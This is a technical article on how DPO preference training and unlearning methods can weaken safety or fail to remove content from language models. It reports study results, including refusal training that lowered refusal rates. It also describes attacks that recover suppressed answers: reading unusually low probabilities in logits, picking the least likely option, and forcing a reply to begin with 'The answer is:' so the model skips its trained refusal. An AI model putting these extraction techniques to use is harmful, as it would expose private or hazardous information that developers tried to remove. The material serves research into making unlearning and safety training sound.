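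Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. Each logarithm measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, scales these changes, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ maps the difference between them to a number between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose that training then halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a hundredth of its starting value. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.52, even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer.

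Unlike in gradient ascent, the updates in DPO weaken as the two answers move apart, because the slope contains the factor $\beta(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the loss. They weaken slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability ratio of the preferred answer to the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before $\beta(1 - a)$ falls to a fifth of its initial value. For answers of 100 tokens, however, that takes a relative change of only about 25 percent per token.

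Suppose the preferred answer about Doe is "I don't know" and the rejected one is "He is a carpenter". At the first word, both answers follow the same question, so their effects on every token except "I" and "He" cancel. The logit of "I" rises and that of "He" falls. After "He is a", the preferred answer no longer directly affects the logits, and they change as in the earlier table. If the rejected answer were "He is a woodworker", the model would learn to start with "I", but after "He is a" it could become more likely to continue with "carpenter". A user who supplied those three words could then get the secret more reliably than before.

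### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two public collections of preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of both answers in the pair and of many other answers, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of the pair, answers to unrelated questions and random strings of words.

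During DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected answers widened as intended, but both became less likely. Their paraphrases also became less likely, and those of rejected answers fell faster than those of preferred ones, as we would expect if paraphrases share features with the originals. Since every answer they tracked was declining, the researchers looked at the model's most likely token at each position. The summed log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. If the answers were 100 tokens long, the typical probability of such a token would have risen from about 32 to 53 percent. The summed log probability rose faster than that of the preferred answers did in ordinary fine-tuning, where the model trains on them directly.

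Training against unlikely answers therefore strengthened whatever the model was already most likely to write, which may not be what people prefer. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. They also found that more fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO made the squeezing worse, because the rejected answers started out even less likely.

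Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before starting DPO. This makes the rejected answers more probable beforehand, because pushing down an already improbable answer does the most damage to the model's other outputs. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47 percent of comparisons with the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent when ChatGPT judged the answers and 60 percent when Claude did.

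In this case, training the model to write a text made later training against that text work better. This would be a poor way to remove a secret or a weapon recipe, because the first stage teaches the model what the developer wants to remove. The experiment used one model with 1.8 billion parameters and conversations in which even the rejected answer was often reasonable. The first stage is also unnecessary if the model already produces "carpenter" readily, because the word is then likely before the training against it begins.

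### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a case where this kind of training directly damaged safety. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled the answers. Refusals ranked above harmful answers, and a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, broke ties. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

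Training reduced the share of training requests that Gemma refused from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and the share that Llama refused from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The drops on test requests were similar. Because the models were fairly safe to begin with, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals in more than 70 percent of the training pairs. After training, Llama wrote an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme, even though both answers in the pair for that request were refusals. The preferred answer said that the model could not write the email, and the rejected answer said that it couldn't help with a pyramid scheme.

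Both of those refusals restate the request, but the experiment gives little evidence that the repeated words lowered the refusal rate. The rate dropped both when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of two refusals and when they trained on pairs of two harmful answers. In both kinds of pair, the two answers resemble each other.

To isolate the cause, Razin and colleagues trained three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the models were trained by DPO to prefer, for example, "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one stage of training, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where a preferred answer becomes less likely. They consider it benign if the probability shifts to answers with a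 similar meaning, and catastrophic if it shifts to answers with the opposite meaning.

The squeezing arithmetic with fixed features can't explain this result. "No" and "Never" follow exactly the same text, so their effects on other logits cancel, and "No" ought to gain. The explanation lies in the movement of the internal state. As DPO moves the state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, the logit of any word $z$ changes in proportion to

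$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

Suppose that each vector has only two entries, one for negation and one for plainness. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1.5, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), because "No" is less emphatic and plainer. The dot product of this difference with "Yes" is 1.5, and with "No" it is 0.5. Most of the shared negation has cancelled, and what remains points more towards "Yes" than towards "No". Training also pushes "No" up directly, but the movement towards "Yes" can outweigh that push.

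The single-token results are less alarming than they look, partly because the published falls are the largest between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. In the eight stable runs with OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained about 40 percentage points within five steps, but by step 25 other spellings of "no" had gained the most. In Llama-3-8B, when the preferred answer was "Sure", words such as "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top gainers in only one of five runs. The reversal of meaning was often brief, whereas the drop in refusals was still present when training ended.

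For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement from the internal states. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Bigl\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\| \sum_k h^+_k \Bigr\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and the rejected answer. The first term is large when the two answers produce similar states, and the second subtracts the preferred answer's similarity with itself. A high score means that the model represents the two answers very similarly. The researchers trained on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs with different scores, and groups with higher scores always produced larger drops in the preferred answers' probability. Measures based on shared wording did not predict these drops.

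They then kept only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, about 18 pairs. Training on these raised the refusal rate more than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answers did. Fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, which could explain why the refusal rate didn't drop, but hardly why it rose. The preferred answers still lost probability on average, by 45.7 units of log probability in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is evidently a poor guide to safety unless one also knows which answers become more likely instead.

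Another comparison used refusals and harmful answers that other models had written and people had labelled. Each pair had a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. The refusals became more likely and refusal rates did not fall, so training on harmful content as the rejected answer was safer than leaving it out and contrasting two refusals. Learning rate partly confounds the comparison, because the researchers used the highest stable rate in each case, and it was five times lower for the pairs with harmful answers. Ren and Sutherland's analysis implies that large steps amplify squeezing, so a lower learning rate might have reduced the harm from the pairs of refusals too.

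Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully in many models, and they don't claim that the failure is universal. Ren and Sutherland favour taking rejected answers from the model's own output, so that training lowers the probability of text the model was already likely to produce. Razin and colleagues' result shows that this remedy has limits, because both the preferred and the rejected answers in their failed safety runs came from the model itself.

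More recent work mostly attributes squeezing to how hard DPO pushes down rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's mechanism for limiting the push is often too weak to suppress it on these answers. The paper concludes that squeezing comes from this unregulated push and is not inherent in preference optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that softening the push on the rejected answer markedly reduces squeezing. A thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reaches the same conclusions as Ren and Sutherland, but it uses the same framework, so it adds little independent support.

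The 2026 work also describes a rival explanation, according to which DPO must lower the probability of preferred answers. If those answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

because KL divergence is never negative. The mathematics is sound, but preferred answers need not be typical of the reference model. In Razin and colleagues' runs with human-labelled pairs, they came from other models and gained 54.6 units of log probability in Gemma, so the decline is not inevitable.

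### Learning a text only as something to avoid

In all these experiments, the model could already produce the text that gained probability. Training against a text might also teach that text to a model that had never seen it. To make one password less likely than all others, a model has to store something about that password, which it might later use to write the password.

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, built an experiment to find out whether this can happen. He generated random passwords of 16 tokens, drawn from an alphabet of 26, and used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. A model that has memorised nothing can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/26. There were 2,560 passwords to avoid, each of which appeared 60 times in training, and the training had three phases:

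1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". These never repeated, so it learned the format and the alphabet but no particular password.
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords over the 2,560 forbidden ones, again after "regular". The forbidden passwords became extremely unlikely.
3. Ordinary next-token training taught it to write 95 percent of the forbidden passwords after a different word, "reverse". The training from the earlier phases continued alongside.

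The test used the remaining 5 percent, or 128 passwords, which the model had seen only as rejected answers. After "reverse", their probability per token rose from about 3.8 to 4.3 percent, an average of 13 percent above chance. The result held over eight runs with different passwords (p < 0.0003). New random passwords stayed slightly below chance, so the measure itself is unlikely to have produced the rise.

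This meets the strict test of reinforcement in the recovery sense. The passwords were random, so the model could not have learned them beforehand, and training against them made them easier to extract than before. But the effect is tiny. An increase of 13 percent per token makes a whole password about seven times as likely, but the odds are still roughly one in 6,000 billion billion. Roger also measured the passwords when they were most likely during the third phase, and the curves show that the increase was temporary.

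The effect also disappeared without the two prefixes, and it appeared only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. Roger also had to freeze half of the network's layers during the second phase so that training could not change them. One sentence in the paper's results refers to the first half, but the method description and the relevant graph's caption both refer to the second. Only the second half fits Roger's explanation in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, his blog post about the experiment. If the model stored the passwords in its last layer, it could lower their probability there but could not reuse them in other contexts. Freezing the later layers forces it to store them earlier.

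Roger calls this a "worst-case toy setting" and makes no claim about what happens in practice. The third phase rewarded the model for writing thousands of forbidden passwords on cue, which encouraged it to learn a general rule such as "after this word, write what you normally avoid". A developer is unlikely to do that on purpose, but something similar could happen by accident if rejected answers contained useful material, such as working code next to a security flaw, and later training rewarded the model for reproducing the useful parts. Roger expects the frozen layers to matter less in much larger networks. He later added Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to his comparison. Only some of the models in the comparison show the effect.

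It is unclear how the model did this. Roger sketches a circuit that stores each password and multiplies the stored signal by −1 after "regular" and by +1 after "reverse". He doubts that the real network contains such a simple circuit, because that circuit would recover the held-out passwords perfectly, and the model did not.

The experiment matters most for content that the model doesn't already know, such as a leaked password or an unpublished flaw in a program. Putting such content into rejected answers exposes the model to it for the first time, and Roger advises laboratories to limit it even in examples that carry the lowest reward. The experiment matters less for most harmful requests, which models could usually answer before safety training, and for Doe's trade, which the model already knew.

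Roger points out a simpler leak that also affects known facts. A user who can see the model's logits can look for words that are suspiciously unlikely. If "plumber", "cook" and "teacher" each have a probability of a few percent after "John Doe works as a", and "carpenter" has one in a billion, the user can infer that "carpenter" is the answer. To avoid this, the developer would have to stop lowering the probability of "carpenter" once it was about as likely as other trades, and the DPO loss doesn't make training stop there.

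## Unlearning methods that train on the text to be forgotten

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the answer "carpenter" without limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers it by less and less as the answer becomes less likely. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" trains the model to give that reply instead. All three methods show the model the question about John Doe again, and the first two also train on the answer.

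### Three losses

For a question $x$ in the forget set, let $y$ be the answer to forget and $\tilde{y}$ the reply "I don't know". The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. For each question, the losses are

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

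$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

The loss is computed only on the answer, so the model takes the question, including Doe's name, as input but isn't trained to write it or to avoid writing it. The methods differ in how they treat the answer. If the answer is "John Doe works as a carpenter", gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of every token, including the name and "works as a", unless the developer masks those tokens.

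"I don't know" training leaves the true answer out of the training text. After the question, a training step raises the logit of "I" and lowers the logit of "John", the first word of the true answer. The model isn't trained to predict the word after "John Doe works as a", so the probability of "carpenter" there changes only because the two contexts share weights.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained the NPO loss from DPO by dropping the preferred answer. Write $r$ for the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. Differentiating the loss shows that an NPO update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

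$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the answer has ten tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $r^{\beta}$ is simply the factor by which a typical token's probability has changed, and the weight shrinks as follows:

| Typical token's probability | Whole answer's probability | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the original | About a thousandth | 0.67 | 1 |
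| A tenth | One ten-billionth | 0.18 | 1 |
| A hundredth | $10^{-20}$ of the original | 0.02 | 1 |

NPO therefore has the brake that gradient ascent lacks. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the brake, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it can also shrink before the model has forgotten the fact. If only the probability of "John" as the first word fell, to a millionth of its original value, the weight for the entire sentence would drop to 0.40. Training would then push down less on "carpenter", even if that word were still likely after "John Doe works as a".

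### The TOFU benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fixed details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions in advance. In an early version without these details, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "tides".

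To use the benchmark, a researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The authors are invented, so the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. A second model, fine-tuned without those 2, 10 or 20, shows what perfect forgetting would look like. The questions cover the authors to be forgotten, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so the researcher can see how far any damage to other knowledge extends.

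Maini and colleagues wanted to catch models that no longer give the exact answer but still favour it over false ones. Their truth ratio compares the two:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of several false answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the true answer}}$$

The benchmark divides the average probability a model gives to false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer, after adjusting each probability for answer length. If the paraphrase has a probability of 0.5 and the false answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, and the model clearly favors the correct answer. A ratio near 1 means that it favors neither. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase to 0.05 and the false answers stay at 0.1, the ratio rises to 2, and the model now favors the false answers. Forget quality, the benchmark's main score for forgetting, is the p-value of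 a statistical test that compares these ratios with those of a model that was never trained on the removed authors. A model can fail this test by favoring false answers as well as by still favoring the correct ones.

This helps explain what happened when Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while the model's performance on everything else dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. The updates had moved the model towards the desired state and then past it. With NPO, the model diverged from the original much more slowly, and NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the task was to forget half of TOFU's fictitious authors. The slower change has a drawback, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

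In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran all three methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat to make it forget 20 authors. The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answers and, after the slash, how much of those answers appeared in the model's replies (ROUGE-L). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Removed authors | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
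| Gradient ascent | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.35 / 0.54 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.68 / 0.02 |

Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors almost as much as its knowledge of the removed ones. Adding the retain loss made gradient ascent far more selective, but left the removed answers more probable than gradient ascent alone did.

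The model trained on "I don't know" produced almost nothing of the correct answers, yet those answers kept two thirds of their probability per token. This probability is measured by giving the model the correct words up to each position, which takes it past the point where it would have started to refuse. Some of the remaining probability belongs to names and ordinary words that any model could predict from the question. As with the refusal statements attached to "shoot" and "steal", the refusal spread to other questions. The model refused nearly all of them, including those about other authors and about real ones.

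### Traces of suppression

Scholten and colleagues looked for side effects that TOFU's own scores miss. They turned 84 of the questions about removed authors into multiple-choice questions and rephrased the correct option so that it didn't match the text used in unlearning. They then tried answering each question with the option the model considered least likely.

After NPO, this worked well on the questions where one option had a very low probability, because that option was often the correct one. The low probability thus revealed the answer that the model had stopped giving. An attacker who can see the probabilities can identify these questions and ignore the others. Roger had pointed out this leak for rejected answers in general. The rephrasing shows that the suppression had spread from the exact words to other wordings of the same fact. NPO's shrinking weight evidently doesn't stop the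 training early enough to prevent this.

Scholten and colleagues used 100 Wikipedia passages to test how unlearning affects words in unrelated contexts. For each token that also occurs in the forget set, they compared its probability under the NPO model with its probability under a model that was not trained on data about the removed authors. The probability was 0.12 lower on average under the NPO model. Many tokens that were almost certain under the comparison model had a probability near zero under the NPO model.

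A drop of 12 percentage points is large, but it doesn't mean that secrets became harder to write about, because most tokens in a forget set are ordinary connecting tokens, such as "works" and "as" in Doe's case. The comparison also covers only tokens from the forget set, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from training against them in particular. If NPO had damaged the model's predictions generally, these tokens would have lost probability too.

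"I don't know" training at first seemed more robust. Scholten and colleagues found that even the most revealing of 100 sampled replies contained less of the information than before. But when they made the reply begin with "The answer is:", much of the missing information returned. Training had raised the probability of "I" as the first word, and the attack skipped that word. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' table, in which the model refused while the correct answers remained fairly likely.

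Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's replies that it has undergone unlearning, without seeing its probabilities. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) examined a 34-billion-parameter model after RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal states on hazardous topics. Its replies to 3,000 hazardous questions were often incoherent, and a simple measure of fluency separated them from the original model's replies. On 3,000 general questions, the two models' replies did not differ on this measure. An outsider could therefore learn which topic someone tried to remove, but not the removed answers.

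None of these results shows reinforcement in the plainest sense. Gradient ascent and NPO make the answer less likely after the question, as intended, and "I don't know" training makes the model stop writing it. In other contexts, the measured probability also falls after NPO. This spillover harms the model, but it is the opposite of the increase that reinforcement would cause.

When forgotten content can be recovered after unlearning, the method has failed to remove it, but this doesn't show that unlearning strengthened it. An answer that reappears after the prompt "The answer is:" was already in the model before unlearning and was easier to get then. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that information similarly survived NPO with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. The model often connected well-known people's attributes by reconstructing the forgotten name in its reasoning,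 while it connected obscure people's attributes without the name. Later training on related text can also restore content that a model no longer gives after unlearning.

Looking for the least likely option could reveal a fact that the model never learned. Suppose a model has no idea what Doe does, and gives "carpenter", "plumber", "cook" and "teacher" 25 percent each. If training against the correct answer, "carpenter", lowers its share to almost nothing, an outsider can identify Doe's job by picking the option with the lowest share. This would count as reinforcement in the recovery sense, because the attempt to delete the fact would have added it to the model. Scholten and colleagues tested only facts that the model had already learned, and the training made those harder to find.

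### Requests that don't match what the model knows

TOFU's forget sets contain exactly what the model learned about the chosen authors, but a real request will seldom match what a model learned so exactly. Doe can't see which facts about him a company's model has learned, so he may leave some out and include others it never learned. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch forget-set misalignment. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should evaluate the forget set instead of taking it as given.

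Kim and colleagues built such mismatches from TOFU. For each of 20 authors they took 15 facts and divided them into three groups of five:

- facts that the model learned and the request names
- facts that the model learned and the request omits
- facts that the model never saw but the request names

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the first ten facts about each of these authors and on everything about the other 180. Then they ran gradient ascent on two versions of the request. The partial request contained the 100 known facts to be removed. The broad request added the 100 facts the model had never seen. The table shows the average per-token probability of the correct answers at different points.

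| Request and number of updates | Known, requested | Known, omitted | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Partial, 24 updates | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| Partial, 60 updates | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Broad, 24 updates | 0.623 | 0.734 | 0.744 |
| Broad, 60 updates | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

With the partial request, the omitted facts lost only about as much probability as facts about authors not targeted for removal. After 60 updates, the gap between the two groups was about three percentage points. Forgetting an author's birthplace had made the model worse in general, with almost no additional effect on the same author's other details.

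The researchers checked this with the product of two gradients, which approximates how a training step on one text changes the loss on another. They computed it for the omitted facts and subtracted the same figure for the other authors to remove the effect of general damage. The difference stayed close to zero throughout training and was also close to zero in the larger forget sets they used later.

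The broad request did much more harm to what the model knew about the other authors. After 48 updates, both runs had reduced knowledge of the requested facts by about the same amount, to 0.327 and 0.350, but knowledge of the other authors was 0.669 after the partial request and 0.435 after the broad one. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this damage, based on gradient measurements, to the facts the model had never seen. They explain that the model has no stored memory of such a fact, so training against it disturbs what the model knows about everyone else.

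The size of the update supports the same conclusion. Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The initial push is 0.005 for a token with a probability of 0.995, and 0.9, or 180 times as strong, for an unknown birthplace with a probability of 0.1. Facts the model doesn't know therefore account for most of the change to its weights early in training. These are also the unlikely targets for which Ren and Sutherland found the strongest squeezing.

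Whether the never-known facts themselves became likelier is the question that matters most for the worry about repetition, and the paper doesn't report their probabilities. The same approximation suggests that they became less likely. The broad request averages two gradients, $g_K$ for the known facts and $g_N$ for the unknown ones, so the loss on the unknown facts changes by about

$$\Delta L(N) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|g_N\|^2 + g_K \cdot g_N\right)$$

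The first term is always positive. The unknown answers would become more likely after their own questions only if training against the known facts raised their probability enough to outweigh that term, which seems improbable.

A lower probability wouldn't rule out that the model had learned those answers, because it may now single them out. Kim and colleagues' design would make this easy to test. For each never-known fact, one could write several false alternatives and compare the truth ratio before and after unlearning. Before unlearning, the true answer should rank no differently from the false ones. If it regularly ranked last afterwards, the model would have learned something private about a person from the deletion request.

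### Asking the model what it knows

*Confess What You Know* addresses this problem by building the forget set from the model's own statements. The researchers give the model only a person's name and ask it five times to recall everything it can. OpenAI's GPT-4o then breaks the replies into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Doe, occupation, carpenter". If a value has details of its own, the researchers prompt the model for them. When the model names a book, for example, they may ask when it was published.

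GPT-4o then turns each fact into a question with a short answer. To filter out made-up claims, the researchers have the original model answer each question five more times, and they discard the fact if a separate classifier finds that the new answers tend to contradict it. They deliberately keep false statements that the model repeats consistently in the forget set, because users would encounter them too. The process takes about four minutes per author.

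This procedure produced 300 questions for the 20 TOFU authors, compared with 400 in the benchmark's own forget set. Under a strict matching rule, the questions covered 38 percent of the facts the model had learned, and 43 percent of the questions matched a learned fact. The rule does not count a match when two short questions together cover one long answer, so these percentages may understate the overlap. An alternative procedure, modelled on another benchmark, produced 4,000 questions that matched far less well.

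| Source of the forget set | Removed authors | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU's own forget set | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Free recall by a model | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| The 4,000-question procedure | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| The model's filtered statements | 0.37 | 0.62 |

These are again average probabilities per token after gradient ascent. Training against the filtered statements preserved the most knowledge of other authors and removed nearly as much about the targets as the benchmark's own data did. Surprisingly, it preserved more than training against the correct forget set, possibly because the answers in the filtered statements are short. Training against "Taipei" lowers the probability of one place name, whereas training against a full sentence also lowers the probability of the ordinary words around it. Kim and colleagues didn't separate this effect from that of better matching.

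The method's clearest privacy advantage is that it avoids training on facts that Doe supplies and the model never knew. But it still uses private text in training, because the developer has the model write out what it knows about Doe, keeps the list, and trains against it. When GPT-4o is the sorting model, the list also goes to another company, although two small open models sorted almost as well.

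### Whether forgetting spreads to related facts

Other work has found that unlearning can affect data close to the data it targets. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such findings, under names such as "transfer unlearning" and "ripple effect". In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that unlearns a fact also forgets related facts, using 12 invented people with ten private attributes each. For each attribute, one question-and-answer pair stated the fact to forget, such as that a patient named John has diabetes, and another stated something from which a reader could infer it, such as that John needs regular insulin injections.

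Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on target facts and related facts, then ran gradient ascent on the target facts alone. The model's answers about the related facts also got worse, although this decline stopped towards the end of the ten passes through the data. Wang and colleagues explain the spread by the angle between gradients. The more closely the updates for "diabetes" and "insulin" point in the same direction, the more removing the fact about diabetes damages the model's answers about insulin.

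This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who found no spread beyond general damage, because the two studies measured spread differently. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract the decline in knowledge about people outside the request. In Kim and colleagues' table, scores on the omitted facts also fell, from 0.996 to 0.624, and only the comparison with other authors showed that this had little to do with the target. The facts tested also differ, since insulin use implies diabetes but an author's birthplace implies nothing about her prizes. Forgetting may well spread to facts linked by implication without spreading to everything about a person. Testing this would require applying Kim and colleagues' correction to Wang and colleagues' pairs.

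Wang and colleagues also argue that related facts let a model work out what it has forgotten. For example, a model that forgets Doe is a carpenter but remembers that he builds staircases and belongs to the carpenters' union can still guess his job. In their experiment, unlearning only the target facts worked less well in a model that had also learned related facts than in one that had learned only the targets. Unlearning the related facts along with the targets removed the targets more thoroughly. This doesn't prove that the model was reasoning from the related facts, because the extra texts also gave it more practice with each person, and the researchers didn't include a version with the same number of unrelated facts.

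Their remedy needs no list of related facts. It takes the total change in the weights that unlearning has produced, $v$, and continues in the same direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + (1 + \alpha)\,v$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, for example, every weight moves 50% further. On the invented people, the extra step reduced recall of both the target and the related facts, and slightly reduced general ability. On TOFU, the gain was largest with two authors to remove and faded with twenty, where the original updates were already poor. When the researchers combined the extra step with plain gradient ascent, large values of $\alpha$ made forget quality worse again. Because the extra step moves the weights further in the same direction, it may also strengthen the suppression that reveals the answers, an effect the reported scores would only partly measure.

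### Memorising the text in order to forget it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, extend the weights in a similar way but begin by strengthening the text. They take the original model $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and train it with the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set, so that it memorises "John Doe works as a carpenter" even better. A penalty keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The result, $\theta_{\text{mem}}$, serves only to show which way memorising moves the weights. The final model lies on the other side of the original:

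$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

If a weight was 0.50 in the original model and memorising raised it to 0.53, an $\alpha$ of 4 sets it to 0.38. This works only to the extent that moving the weights backwards reverses the effect of moving them forwards, which is roughly true for small changes.

This detour is appealing because memorising, unlike gradient ascent, slows down by itself. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the final direction is much like NPO's and almost opposite to memorising's. For a single small step, the detour and gradient ascent would be nearly the same, because the gradient of memorising is the gradient of forgetting with its sign reversed. The difference comes from taking many steps and from how the retain penalty shapes them.

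On TOFU with a Llama 2 model, an $\alpha$ of 4 gave a forget quality of 0.063, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. The model's answers about the retained authors also stayed closer to the truth. But all the methods scored far below a retrained model, which has a forget quality of 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 8 halved the forget quality.

The second test used BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark. The columns show how well each model reproduced the articles word for word, answered questions about them, and answered questions about material it should have kept.

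| Model | Word-for-word recall | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the removed articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Memorise and reverse, $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| Memorise and reverse, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |

Gradient ascent and NPO destroyed the model here, while memorising and reversing left the retained knowledge almost untouched. A model that had never seen the articles would still answer a third of the questions, as the benchmark scores them, from general knowledge and wording that news reports share. Huang and colleagues count the very low scores at $\alpha = 4$ as a success, but a score of 1.6 is far below that level and looks like the suppression that Scholten and colleagues found after NPO. The scores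 at $\alpha = 2$ are closer to those of a model that never learned the text. A separate check for signs that the model had trained on the articles gave results outside the target range at every setting tested.

Repetition reinforces the text in the intermediate model, as intended. The finished model is less likely to produce the text than the original was, so whether each training step strengthens or weakens the text, and in what order, matters more than how often the text appears. The strengthening helps with the later removal, as in Ren and Sutherland's remedy, where a model first learned the answers it would later train against. This training also creates a second set of weights that encodes Doe's trade more strongly than the original did, and the developer has to delete those weights as carefully as the data.

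## Unlearning methods that leave the text out

Partial Model Collapse (PMC) trains a model on its own answers to a sensitive question and never on a stored copy of the correct one. Scholten and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training. It builds on model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a lottery machine that holds balls in ten colours. Someone draws 100 balls, refills the machine in the proportions she drew, and repeats. The proportions drift by chance, a colour that is not drawn in one round never returns, and eventually only one colour is left. If every refill also includes a fixed stock of the colours she wants to keep, only the other colours disappear.

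With chance alone, "carpenter" could easily be the answer that survives. PMC therefore adds a score that favours answers unlike the original one.

### One round of training

For the question "What does John Doe do for a living?", a round of PMC works like this:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness.
2. A program scores each answer by how little it resembles the answer the model gave before unlearning.
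3. The program picks one answer, favouring high scores.
4. Ordinary next-token training makes the chosen answer more likely.
5. The same update includes questions and answers from the retain set.

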